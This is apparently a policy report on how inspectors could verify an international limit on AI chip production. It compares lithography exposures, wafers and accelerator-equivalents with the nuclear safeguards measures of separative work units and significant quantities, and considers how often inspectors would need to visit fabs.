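Each added exposure has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer. Patel says layers must align to within about 3 nm. The finest wires in N+3 are only about 10 nm apart, so a 3 nm error could take up nearly a third of the gap. Each added exposure also requires coating, etching and cleaning steps that can ruin dies. If a fab exposes 12 critical layers three times instead of once, and each of the 24 extra exposures ruins 1% of the dies, it loses about 21% of its output.

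### An exchange rate between DUV and EUV

The number of DUV exposures that replace one EUV exposure, for the same computing power, is

exchange rate = exposures per critical layer × (EUV yield / DUV yield) × (EUV chip performance / DUV chip performance)

This assumes dies of equal size. The EUV side is the H100, with a yield of 46%.

The American Enterprise Institute gives a figure of two to four exposures per critical layer. It counts about a dozen critical layers, which matches the 12 EUV exposures assumed for the H100. Inspectors could check the number of exposures on a finished chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of lithography masks for N+3 from the same phone processor.

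Of all the inputs, yield has the weakest evidence. The American Enterprise Institute gives yields "as low as 20 percent" for SMIC's 5 nm process, citing a news item from March 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3, SMIC's newest process in volume production, as a scaled version of the company's 7 nm technology, so it is less advanced than the "5 nm" label suggests. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects "significant yield challenges" but gives no figure. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports only rumours of poor yields on large dies.

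The 20% figure is also hard to interpret without a die size. If it applies to a 140 mm² phone processor, the defect model used for the H100 implies that only one in 10,000 dies of 800 mm² would work, too few for anyone to sell AI chips of that size. If it applies to the larger die, SMIC has about twice as many defects per square centimetre as assumed for TSMC, which is believable. The calculation uses 20% as the low value and assumes 40% as the high one.

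The performance ratio is uncertain too. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made at 7 nm, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so an H100 does about 3.2 times as much. But part of that gain came from better design, which Huawei could partly copy at 7 nm. Transistor density gives a lower bound of 1.2, since Ahmad and Wagner measure 113 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and put TSMC's 5 nm process at about 138 million.

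The table combines these ranges. The last two rows apply to the middle case of 32,000 accelerator-equivalents, with 65 dies and 80 DUV exposures per wafer. The time is for one scanner running nonstop at 275 wafers per hour.

| | Best for DUV | Middle | Worst for DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per critical layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| DUV yield | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Performance ratio | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
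| DUV exposures per EUV exposure | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| All DUV exposures, middle case | 120,000 | 260,000 | 620,000 |
| Time on one scanner | 18 days | 40 days | 95 days |

The figure of 80 exposures comes from the American Enterprise Institute, which counts more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip. Fabs can print some of the coarser layers on cheaper machines without immersion, so the table may overstate how many exposures the immersion scanners must make.

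The institute itself estimates that a DUV-only wafer takes 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours as TSMC's wafers. This ratio is lower because it covers the whole wafer, including the many layers that both kinds of fab print with DUV, and leaves out yield and performance.

China has far more DUV capacity than Huawei's chips require. The institute estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, each with a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposures a year. It reports that Huawei wants 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. At 13 good dies per wafer, that would take about 9.8 million exposures, or roughly eight scanners running at half their theoretical maximum. If each die performed like an A100, the year's output would equal about 500,000 H100s, or nearly 16 middle cases. Scanners therefore probably do not limit Huawei's output at present. The institute names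 memory and packaging as further bottlenecks.

The exchange rate will also change, so a fixed rating for DUV scanners would soon be out of date. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process to approach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which would narrow the performance gap, but at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and plans new chips every year through 2029.

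### Should DUV scanners have a larger threshold?

An agreement could put DUV scanners in a second class with a larger threshold, as the IAEA does for uranium below 20% enrichment. More chips would then have to go missing before inspectors treated the loss as significant.

The argument for a second class is that DUV machines mostly print ordinary chips. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, almost three times its EUV sales that year, and many went to fabs that make no AI processors. Even the AI boom increases demand for simpler chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the company's record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to AI-related demand for products such as power, memory and controller chips. Strict inspection of every DUV fab would cost a lot and mostly find chips for cars and phones.

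But a fab can switch its machines to AI chips. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. On paper, one building made advanced chips and was under American sanctions, while the other ran older processes and could import equipment freely. They conclude that regulators should assume they cannot control how a fab uses a machine once the machine is in the country. Ahmad and Wagner report that the technology is also spreading to more fabs, because SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

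The comparison with low-enriched uranium also fails because a working chip from a DUV fab needs no step comparable to further enrichment. An accelerator-equivalent does the same computing whichever scanner printed it. If the threshold for DUV fabs were three times as large, a state could take 96,000 accelerator-equivalents from them before the loss counted as one middle case.

Under the Iran deal, different centrifuges had different SWU ratings, but the significant quantity stayed the same. Negotiators could treat scanners the same way, with one threshold for chips and a lower rating per DUV exposure. To rule out a violation, inspectors should use the rate most favourable to DUV, about three exposures to one. If they used 29 to one and the fab achieved three to one, they would underestimate its capacity about tenfold.

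Inspectors could still visit ordinary fabs less often. The American Enterprise Institute wants export controls to classify scanners by measurable properties, such as wavelength, aperture, immersion and alignment accuracy, instead of by what the buyer says it will make. Inspectors could use the same properties to identify machines that cannot print the critical layers of an AI chip, but they would have to recheck each machine after every upgrade.

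ASML could use its service visits to confirm where each scanner is and how many wafers it has exposed. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) cites an expert who says the company has to maintain these machines about every six months. CNAS, an American think tank, wants governments to stop this servicing in China so that the machines deteriorate. That might reduce China's output, but it would also remove a regular check on the machines.

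### A separate number for memory

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips of DRAM, a computer's working memory. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 170,000 memory wafers, almost three times as many as the wafers needed for processors and other logic chips.

Memory needs fewer EUV exposures per wafer than logic. If the 5 nm logic wafers need 12 exposures each, logic takes about 1.17 million of the 2 million exposures in the same estimate. That leaves about 830,000 for memory, or roughly five per wafer. If the middle case consisted of Rubin chips, the processors would take 8,500 EUV exposures and the memory about 6,400 more. The memory figure is approximate because Patel rounded the 2 million total.

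An agreement could include memory in the chip significant quantity, which in one middle case would then be about 15,000 exposures for processors and memory combined. That would keep a single number, but no plant could use it, because processors and memory usually come from different companies, often in different countries. If an inspector at a memory fab found 6,400 exposures unaccounted for, that would be less than half the threshold, even though the missing memory might be enough for a complete violation.

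The alternative is to give memory its own significant quantity, equal to the memory needed for one significant quantity of chips. An H100 carries 80 GB, so this would be about 2.6 million GB in the middle case and 25,600 GB in the small case. The treaty commentary on If Anyone Builds It would support this approach. It suggests monitoring memory production alongside processor fabrication and packaging, but sets no amount.

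Inspectors would do better to count finished stacks of high-bandwidth memory than wafers. Patel says that this memory holds only a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer area as ordinary DRAM, so a wafer count converts poorly into gigabytes. A violator could try to avoid the count by using ordinary DRAM, but its chips would lose most of their speed. One stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory moves about 2.5 TB of data per second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge moves 64 to 128 GB per second.

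Separate numbers for processors and memory would give inspectors two chances to detect the same violation, because an AI chip needs both, whereas a bomb needs only plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing a loss at each stage, and the two checks are independent, they have a 75% chance of noticing at least one. False alarms would also become more common. If each check had a 5% false-alarm rate, almost 10% of inspection rounds would produce at least one false alarm.

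Setting separate significant quantities for processors and memory also helps against stockpiling. Most of the 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 contained processors from a stock of TSMC wafers imported before American sanctions took effect, according to the American Enterprise Institute. A state could likewise collect processors in one year and memory in another. Inspectors should therefore investigate a missing significant quantity of either part, even if they can account for every unit of the other.

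Memory is another reason to include DUV scanners. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, has no access to EUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner found its memory in some of the Huawei phones they examined and Samsung's in others. This was phone memory, but CXMT could also supply an AI chip programme, and an inspectorate that watched only EUV scanners would miss its output.

### Scanners without a supplier record

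Inspectors can use ASML's shipments to get a starting count of almost all the advanced scanners now in use, but not of machines that China builds itself.

China has a prototype EUV scanner in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters investigation that Jacobs summarises in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. A team that included former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor. At the time of the report, it had produced EUV light but no working chips. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

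Later reports suggest that mass production is still years away. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that a single demonstration is possible but high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within the next decade. Patel expects China to have only a few working EUV machines by 2030. In October 2026 a Shanghai company presented a 15 W EUV light source, compared with more than 500 W for ASML's. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the Shanghai source is three to five years from mass production.

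A weak source could still matter to an inspectorate. If China put the 15 W source into a scanner that otherwise matched ASML's NXE:3800E, the scanner would expose about 11 wafers per hour, under the earlier assumption that exposure takes 60% of the time at full power. No chipmaker would want such a machine, but it could print the processors for the middle case in about seven weeks and those for the small case in half a day. China does not yet have the optics for this, and according to Jacobs, Chinese mirrors still lag behind those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

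Chinese DUV scanners are closer to use. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production of immersion machines. About five are planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to the Straits Times' copy of the report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are to receive the first ones. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

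There are reasons to doubt the programme. An anonymous expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that SMEE, one of the firms whose teams joined Aishengna, had been promising a 28 nm scanner "in half a year" for about a decade. SMEE's best series product was a 90 nm machine. But forecasters may have been too cautious. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that only a month before the news, the AI Futures Project had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Whether 25 machines in two years refute that forecast depends on what counts as commercial scale. Patel thinks China could build around 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030, but calls his estimate "a shot in the dark".

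Even one undeclared Chinese immersion scanner could print between two and ten middle cases a year if it ran at half the rated speed of ASML's and aligned its exposures well enough for multiple patterning.

The trade in used equipment also makes ASML's records less reliable. Engineers built the EUV prototype partly from components of older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of which they bought at auction. A supplier's list may therefore include dismantled scanners and omit the machines built from their parts. To correct the list, states would have to declare their scanner factories, their makers of optics and light sources, and their sales of used machines. Aishengna publishes nothing about its operations and has no website.

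## Which unit comes closest to the separative work unit?

Wafer exposures come closest, provided that inspectors count EUV and DUV exposures separately. A scanner logs each exposure, inspectors can add them up across machines, and an upgrade changes only how fast a scanner makes them. Unlike the SWU, which has a fixed relation to enriched uranium, an exposure has no fixed relation to AI chips, so the parties to an agreement would need a conversion table that they revise as scanners and chips change.

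Calculations without a named source are this report's own. They use the earlier assumptions for the H100 (12 EUV exposures and 30 good dies per wafer) and the middle case of 32,000 H100s.

### Machines and machine time

The simplest candidate is the number of scanners. An inspector can count them and check their serial numbers against ASML's records. Their type is also informative. Wasil and colleagues point out that an inspector who finds EUV scanners in a plant can tell fairly easily what kinds of chips the plant could make.

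The number of scanners measures capacity only if the scanners work at similar speeds. ASML rates the NXE:3600D at 160 wafers per hour and plans a model that will reach 400 or more. A machine built around China's 15 W light source might process 11. A cap on the number of scanners would therefore encourage a state to replace slow machines with fast ones.

Scanner-months also account for time. An inspector would read them from a machine's record of available hours, and the parties could agree to seal a scanner for half the year. But the output of a scanner-month varies widely, from about 28,000 exposures at the fleet's average pace in 2022 to about 145,000 for an NXE:3800E at its full rating and 90% availability. One scanner-month is therefore enough for two to eleven chip significant quantities in the middle case, and an upgrade can add another third.

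### Exposures, doses and layers

Counting exposures directly removes the uncertainty about scanner speed. An upgraded scanner logs exposures faster, but 12,800 are still enough for the middle case.

The exposure count is less reliable when the technology changes. It takes between 3 and 29 DUV exposures to replace one EUV exposure, and Intel found that one exposure on a High-NA machine can replace three ordinary ones. Each kind of scanner therefore needs its own account. Redesigned chips also change the conversion. Using Nvidia's Rubin chips instead of H100s reduces the middle case by a third, to about 8,500 exposures.

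Exposures are also a less stable measure of capacity than the SWU. A centrifuge has nearly the same SWU rating whatever it enriches, but a scanner processes fewer wafers per hour when a layer needs a higher dose. Under the earlier assumption that exposure takes 60% of the time at 30 mJ/cm², an NXE:3800E drops from 220 wafers per hour to 100 when the dose triples. Inspectors could correct for this by weighting each exposure by its dose, so that one at 90 mJ/cm² counts as three at 30. The scanner's hourly capacity would then rise from 220 to 300 units, a much smaller change.

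Dose-weighting would make cheating harder to detect, though. The fab in the earlier example declares a dose of 60 mJ/cm² but uses 50, which lets it fit 114 exposures into the time it declared for 100. Its total light use is still 5% below what it declared, so a cap on dose-weighted exposures would not catch it even if inspectors measured the light perfectly. Inspectors should record the dose separately and leave the exposure count unweighted.

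Patterned wafer layers measure the result rather than the effort. A layer counts once, whether the fab printed it with one EUV exposure or three DUV exposures, so this unit is less affected by a change of scanner than the others. The range between DUV and EUV narrows from 3 to 29 down to 1.4 to 7.4, and the remaining differences come from yield and chip performance.

Layers are hard for an inspector to count. A scanner logs exposures rather than layers, so the inspector would have to get the number of layers from the fab's process records or from a chip that a laboratory has taken apart. In self-aligned patterning, several exposures and film steps together produce one layer, and the fab and the inspector may disagree about where that layer ends. The agreement would also have to define how fine a layer's pattern must be for the layer to count, because a 3 nm chip has about 70 layers and only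 20 of them need EUV.

### Wafers and chips

Finished wafers are easy to count, and upgrading a scanner does not affect the unit. But their contents vary more than those of any other unit. A wafer of H100 dies holds 30 accelerator-equivalents and a wafer of Rubin dies about 75. A wafer from SMIC's DUV process would hold between 4 and 22, and a wafer of phone processors holds none. Switching from H100 to Rubin cuts the number of wafers in the middle case by 60% but the number of exposures by only a third, because each Rubin wafer needs more exposures.

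Accelerator-equivalents need no conversion, because the chip significant quantity is already defined as a number of them. Inspectors can also test the accelerators themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US rule on chip exports to China, requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the performance of each shipment, which the laboratory can do by testing a representative sample. This procedure resembles the one for measuring centrifuges under the Iran deal.

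The unit is much less useful inside a fab. According to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chip manufacturers lack the technology to determine a chip's total processing performance (the US measure of its computing speed) from its design files, so they rely on what customers tell them. The figure can also change after the wafer leaves the fab, because companies often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, and a package with several dies has a higher total than any one of them.

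American regulators have had to use substitutes. Since 2023, a fab has had to investigate further if a customer's design has more than 50 billion transistors and will use high-bandwidth memory. A rule that took effect in November 2026 is based on the designer's status instead. Fabs and packaging plants need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

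| Unit | What an inspector reads | Adds up across machines? | Survives new technology? | Still needed to reach a chip significant quantity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Machines, serial numbers | Only if identical | No | Speed, hours, exposures per wafer, good dies, chip rating | Output per scanner rises with upgrades |
| Scanner-months | Available hours | Only if identical | No | Speed, exposures per wafer, good dies, chip rating | Output per month rises with upgrades |
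| Wafer exposures | Scanner log | Yes, within one class of scanner | Partly | Exposures per wafer, good dies, chip rating | None from upgrades; a third fewer for Rubin |
| Dose-weighted exposures | Scanner log, measured dose | Yes, within one class | Partly | As above, plus dose per layer | Changes whenever a fab changes the dose |
| Patterned wafer layers | Process records, dismantled chips | Yes | Mostly | Layers per wafer, good dies, chip rating | None from upgrades; a third fewer for Rubin |
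| Finished wafers | Wafers leaving the fab | Yes | Partly | Product, good dies, chip rating | None from upgrades; 60% fewer for Rubin |
| Accelerator-equivalents | Tests on finished chips | Yes, but not at the scanner | Mostly | Nothing | Changes with number format; omits memory |

### Why exposures need a conversion table

An inspector can calculate separative work from the weights and enrichments of the feed, product and tails alone, without knowing which machines did the work or what the uranium is for. The same measurements give the same result in any country and any decade.

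An inspector cannot get an equivalent number by measuring a wafer. The number of exposures a wafer needed depends on choices by the chip's designer and the fab, and the same scanners can print very different products. With 100,000 EUV exposures, a fab could have made 250,000 H100s, Rubin dies equivalent to about 375,000 H100s, or no AI chips at all. Inspectors would have to look at the product to find out what the fab made. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips, possibly partway through production, to check that they comply with hardware rules. Inspectors could use the same samples to identify the design and then look up its rating.

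A unit based on optics would reduce the need for a table but not remove it. By the pitch formula used earlier, an EUV scanner can print lines about 3.5 times closer together than an immersion DUV scanner, so it can fit about 12 times as much detail into the same area. That is near the middle estimate of nine DUV exposures to one EUV exposure. But if the lines run in only one direction, as they do in many layers, the gain is only 3.5 times. Someone would have to choose between the two figures, and neither accounts for yield or how well the designer used the detail.

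The SWU involves conventions too. Converting it into significant quantities requires assumptions about the feed and the tails, and the parties to the Iran deal agreed on the IR-1's rating. But these assumptions concern a few quantities that inspectors can measure, and the formula stayed the same when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. A lithography table would need at least four entries for each manufacturing process (exposures per wafer, dies per wafer, yield and chip rating), and most of them would change with the next generation of chips. Each party would also have a reason to argue that its own fabs deserve low ratings.

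### What happened to earlier performance units

The United States has used negotiated units of computing performance in export control since the early 1990s, and has had to revise either the limit or the unit every few years. The first unit was composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised this limit to 1,500 MTOPS.

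*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, gives the later limits for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. Although the categories changed, the limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling every year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and would have been a supercomputer by the 1994 definition.

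The government raised the limit because faster computers had become widely available, although the uses it worried about needed no more computing than before. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a frequently cited anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS Cray. By 2002 the limit was about 200 times that computer's performance. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised officials for basing decisions on availability instead of an assessment of national security. The parties to a chip agreement would face similar commercial pressure to raise their number, although better training methods would be a reason to lower it.

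Three reports in 2000 and 2001, by the General Accounting Office, CSIS and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, recommended dropping MTOPS. One reason was that buyers could link many computers that each stayed below the limit. A congressional committee had found Chinese users doing this. Supporters of MTOPS replied that it provided a common way to classify any computer, and that an imperfect measure was better than none.

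The government kept the approach but replaced the unit. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials acknowledged that MTOPS were hard to calculate. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which could overstate cheap processors' capability for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Officials had considered counting processors, the counterpart of counting scanners, and using formulas that included memory and the connections between processors. Each alternative either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

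The new unit, adjusted peak performance, was a computer's speed on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by one of two weights. The weight was 0.9 for computers with vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers) and 0.3 for the rest. Officials based the weights on benchmark tests and called the lower one a rough approximation. The limit was 0.75, so a vector machine reached it at 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion. The weights made the unit simple to apply, but the limit still had to rise. Two newsletters by the compliance firm Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, record that the government submitted reports to Congress on new limits in 2011 and 2016.

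Total processing performance, the present measure for AI chips, has had a similar but shorter history. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed below the connection limit. A year later the US government dropped that limit and added performance density, which divides a chip's total processing performance by the area of its logic dies. The change brought Nvidia's A800 and H800 under the controls, according to Export Compliance Daily, and was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

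Officials have since added more conditions. Under a January 2026 rule, they review a licence application for China case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, 1% below the processing limit, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The rule names this chip as an example, so officials may have set that limit to fit it.

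A rule released in November 2026 sets a limit on the total across many chips. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that gives Chinese and certain other foreign companies access to more than 12 million units, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or more than twice the small case. The limit also applies to the combined total of linked data centres that share computing resources or workloads.

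A chip agreement could avoid some of these problems by limiting totals. Its conversion table could also rate layers on a sliding scale, like the effective kilogram, so that fabs would gain little by designing just past a cut-off. But the American record suggests that the parties would still need to revise the table often, because companies can redesign products faster than governments usually rewrite rules.

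### One unit or a pair?

The best argument for a single unit is that an agreement about AI chips should count AI chips. Accelerator-equivalents measure the violation directly, and American law already uses a similar total. Inspectors could count and test finished chips where they leave the packaging plant, and fabs would not have to disclose their yields or exposures per wafer. The parties would negotiate one number and would not need to agree on a conversion rate between DUV and EUV.

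But inspectors would then have no measure of what a fab could produce. A fab that made only phone processors would have an output of zero accelerator-equivalents until it switched to AI chips. Nuclear inspectors would have the same problem if they recorded only kilograms of HEU, because a large enrichment plant that had made only reactor fuel would count as zero. The fab could declare a potential output in accelerator-equivalents, but calculating it would require the same conversion table, with the assumptions hidden inside the declaration.

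The alternative is to use two units, exposures for capacity and accelerator-equivalents for the violation, as nuclear safeguards use SWU and kilograms. Inspectors could measure each unit where they would use it. Having two units also makes mistakes easier to correct. Suppose a fab has logged 1.2 million DUV exposures on critical layers, and the table counts nine of them as one EUV exposure. At that rate, the fab could have made about ten middle cases. If inspectors later learn that the true rate is three to one, they can recalculate from the same log and get 31. If the fab had declared only its potential output in accelerator-equivalents, they would have no log to recalculate from.

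Keeping the units separate also lets an agreement account for better training methods and newer chips separately. If training methods become three times as efficient, the middle case falls from 32,000 accelerator-equivalents to 10,700. If fabs also move from H100s to Rubin, the exposures needed fall from 12,800 to about 2,800. An agreement written only in exposures would combine both changes in one number, so a dispute over either would block the revision of both.

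The pair is better for an agreement that gives inspectors access to fabs, but accelerator-equivalents are enough for one that covers only finished chips. The main drawback of the pair is that fabs would have to give inspectors process data they now keep secret. If a fab refused, inspectors could assign it the highest plausible rating, as the Iran deal's negotiators might have done with an untested centrifuge. The fab could then lower its rating only by showing inspectors its records.

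## How often would inspectors have to come?

Inspecting a chip fab about once a month would probably be enough, provided that instruments record the scanners' work and monitor the gates between visits. A wafer is likely to spend at least ten weeks in the fab, so monthly visits would give inspectors two chances to find a diverted one before it left. Packaged chips are only weeks away from use, so a monthly visit could easily come too late for them. This report assumes most of the chip production times, and calculations without a named source are its own.

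### Conversion times and timeliness goals

The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives these estimates of conversion time, from diverted material to finished metal weapon parts, along with the goals for detecting a loss:

| Material diverted | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
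| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the conversion plants, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), officials identified the steps from diverted material to weapon and estimated how long each would take. They planned for a capable state because they could not rule one out.

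For HEU metal, the goal of one month is three to four times the conversion time of 7–10 days. Thomas Cochran called this puzzling in his paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. He accepted the conversion time because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last HEU parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He wanted the goal for each material to match the lower end of its conversion time.

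Even that would not have satisfied Cochran, because ten days is too short for the IAEA's staff to write a report and for its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not possess a significant quantity of such material. He also noted that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

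### Sudden and gradual losses

The timeliness goals apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a single action. Under the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a smaller single removal is also abrupt if it is a large share of the declared stock. In a protracted diversion, the state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity between two full inventories.

An abrupt diversion from a fab might take all at once the 43 carriers of wafers needed for the middle case of 32,000 H100s. A protracted diversion might take a few wafers from each batch, or a few minutes of each scanner's day. More frequent visits would help against abrupt diversion but do little about protracted diversion, which inspectors would have to find in the accounts.

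The IAEA originally applied its goals in much the same way everywhere. From the late 1980s, its Safeguards Criteria fixed how often inspectors visited each type of plant in any state. In 2001 the agency began writing plans for individual states, and it reported that it had 53 by 2014. In each of these states, it had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Longer goals were acceptable there because a state with no hidden conversion plant could not convert diverted material quickly.

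Planners now trace the paths by which a particular state could obtain weapons material, and they set targets for detecting each step. The IAEA's 2022 glossary therefore defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a path. The 2001 edition defined it as a maximum delay tied to conversion time. The newer edition's chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three timeliness goals, but the IAEA's 2025 report on Iran still describes such goals as performance targets that determine how often and how intensively inspectors verify.

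A chip agreement could also set longer intervals for some countries, such as those with scanners but no advanced packaging. This would be safe only if wafers could not leave the country unnoticed. The 1,070 wafers in the middle case weigh about 140 kg without their carriers, so a van could take them to an airport, and a packaging plant abroad could finish them. Inspectors would therefore have to assess trading partners together.

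### Why centrifuge plants needed surprise visits

A commercial enrichment plant normally holds only natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, but the same machines can make HEU. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) therefore lists two goals. Inspectors should detect the diversion of one significant quantity of the declared uranium within a year, and the production and diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) describes a schedule that fits both goals, with one full inventory check a year and 11 monthly visits in between.

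If inspectors only visited monthly, an operator could start making HEU after one visit and stop before the next. Centrifuges hold very little uranium, so a centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours of a change of settings, while the older gaseous diffusion plants took months. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center paper, describes how an operator could also understate the plant's capacity and use the hidden part to enrich undeclared uranium once the inspectors have left.

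In the early 1980s, six countries (Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia) developed an approach called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. They added surprise inspections inside the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stand, to deter HEU production between scheduled visits. Operators worried, as chipmakers would, that inspectors would learn trade secrets. According to Boyer, inspectors ask for access at random, 4 to 12 times a year at plants below one million SWU per year, and the operator must let them in within two hours.

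Larger plants are harder to cover. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, considered a plant with 80,000 centrifuges in eight units and a capacity of four million SWU per year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. If the operator repiped one unit to enrich the output of the other seven, the plant could make 12 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a month. With ten days' stock of 5% uranium, it could make 17. The repiping would take extra time, perhaps only days.

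The researchers proposed scheduling inspections less by the calendar and more by readings from permanent instruments, rather than sending inspectors every week. Monitors on the pipes and scales would track the weight and enrichment of the uranium. About every six hours, each instrument could send two bits of data, showing whether it was working and whether someone should come and look. Since an operator could say a unit had stopped for maintenance, the researchers also suggested cameras and gas sensors to detect repiping. They warned that false alarms would have to be extremely rare, because too many urgent visits would damage the IAEA's credibility and disrupt the plant.

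Iran's programme shows how quickly a suitable inspection interval can become too long. In 2014 Boyer estimated that Iran would need 117 days to make one significant quantity from its uranium enriched to 3.5% at the Natanz plant. Ten years later, Iran had better centrifuges and a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in about a week, and that inspectors might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed their access.

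Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors were to have daily access on request to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, according to an IAEA (2025) report. When Iran greatly expanded its production of uranium enriched to 60%, the agency asked for stronger safeguards at Fordow and got them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025).

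### From each stage to a working cluster

To apply the same reasoning to chips, inspectors need a conversion time for each stage of production. Like the IAEA, they should assume that the violator is prepared and already has the memory stacks, the servers, a packaging line ready to run, and a building with enough power (at least 32 MW for 32,000 H100s). A violator that still had to build the data centre would need much longer.

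The calculation assumes four steps:

- **Fab:** 10 to 15 weeks. This allows 1 to 1.5 days for each of 70 patterned layers, the number that Patel gives for a 3 nm chip.
- **Packaging and testing:** 3 to 6 weeks.
- **Building the servers:** 1 to 3 weeks.
- **Installing and connecting them:** 2 to 4 weeks.

The first two steps together take 13 to 21 weeks, which is consistent with ASML's statement that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. The split between the steps is an assumption, and so are the last two durations. An inspectorate could replace them with records from fabs, packaging plants and data centres. Adding up the remaining steps gives the counterpart to the IAEA's table:

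| Diverted item | Time to a working cluster | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Bare wafer | 16–28 weeks | Low-enriched uranium |
| Wafer halfway through the fab | 11–21 weeks | Low-enriched uranium, lower end |
| Finished logic wafer | 6–13 weeks | Irradiated fuel |
| Packaged accelerator | 3–7 weeks | Between HEU compounds and irradiated fuel |
| Installed cluster | Days at most | Finished weapon |

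These times apply to the middle case. The small case of 320 chips would fill 40 eight-chip servers, which a small team could probably set up in a few days. The large case of 160,000 chips would probably take longer, because packaging lines and installation crews can handle a limited number of chips a week.

The fab time is the most important assumption, and a determined violator might need less time than assumed. Wafers spend much of their time in a fab waiting for the next machine. If the violator always moved its own wafers to the front of the queue and needed only half a day per layer, it would finish them in five weeks. This would delay the other wafers in the fab, which inspectors could notice in the production records.

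### Two limits on the interval

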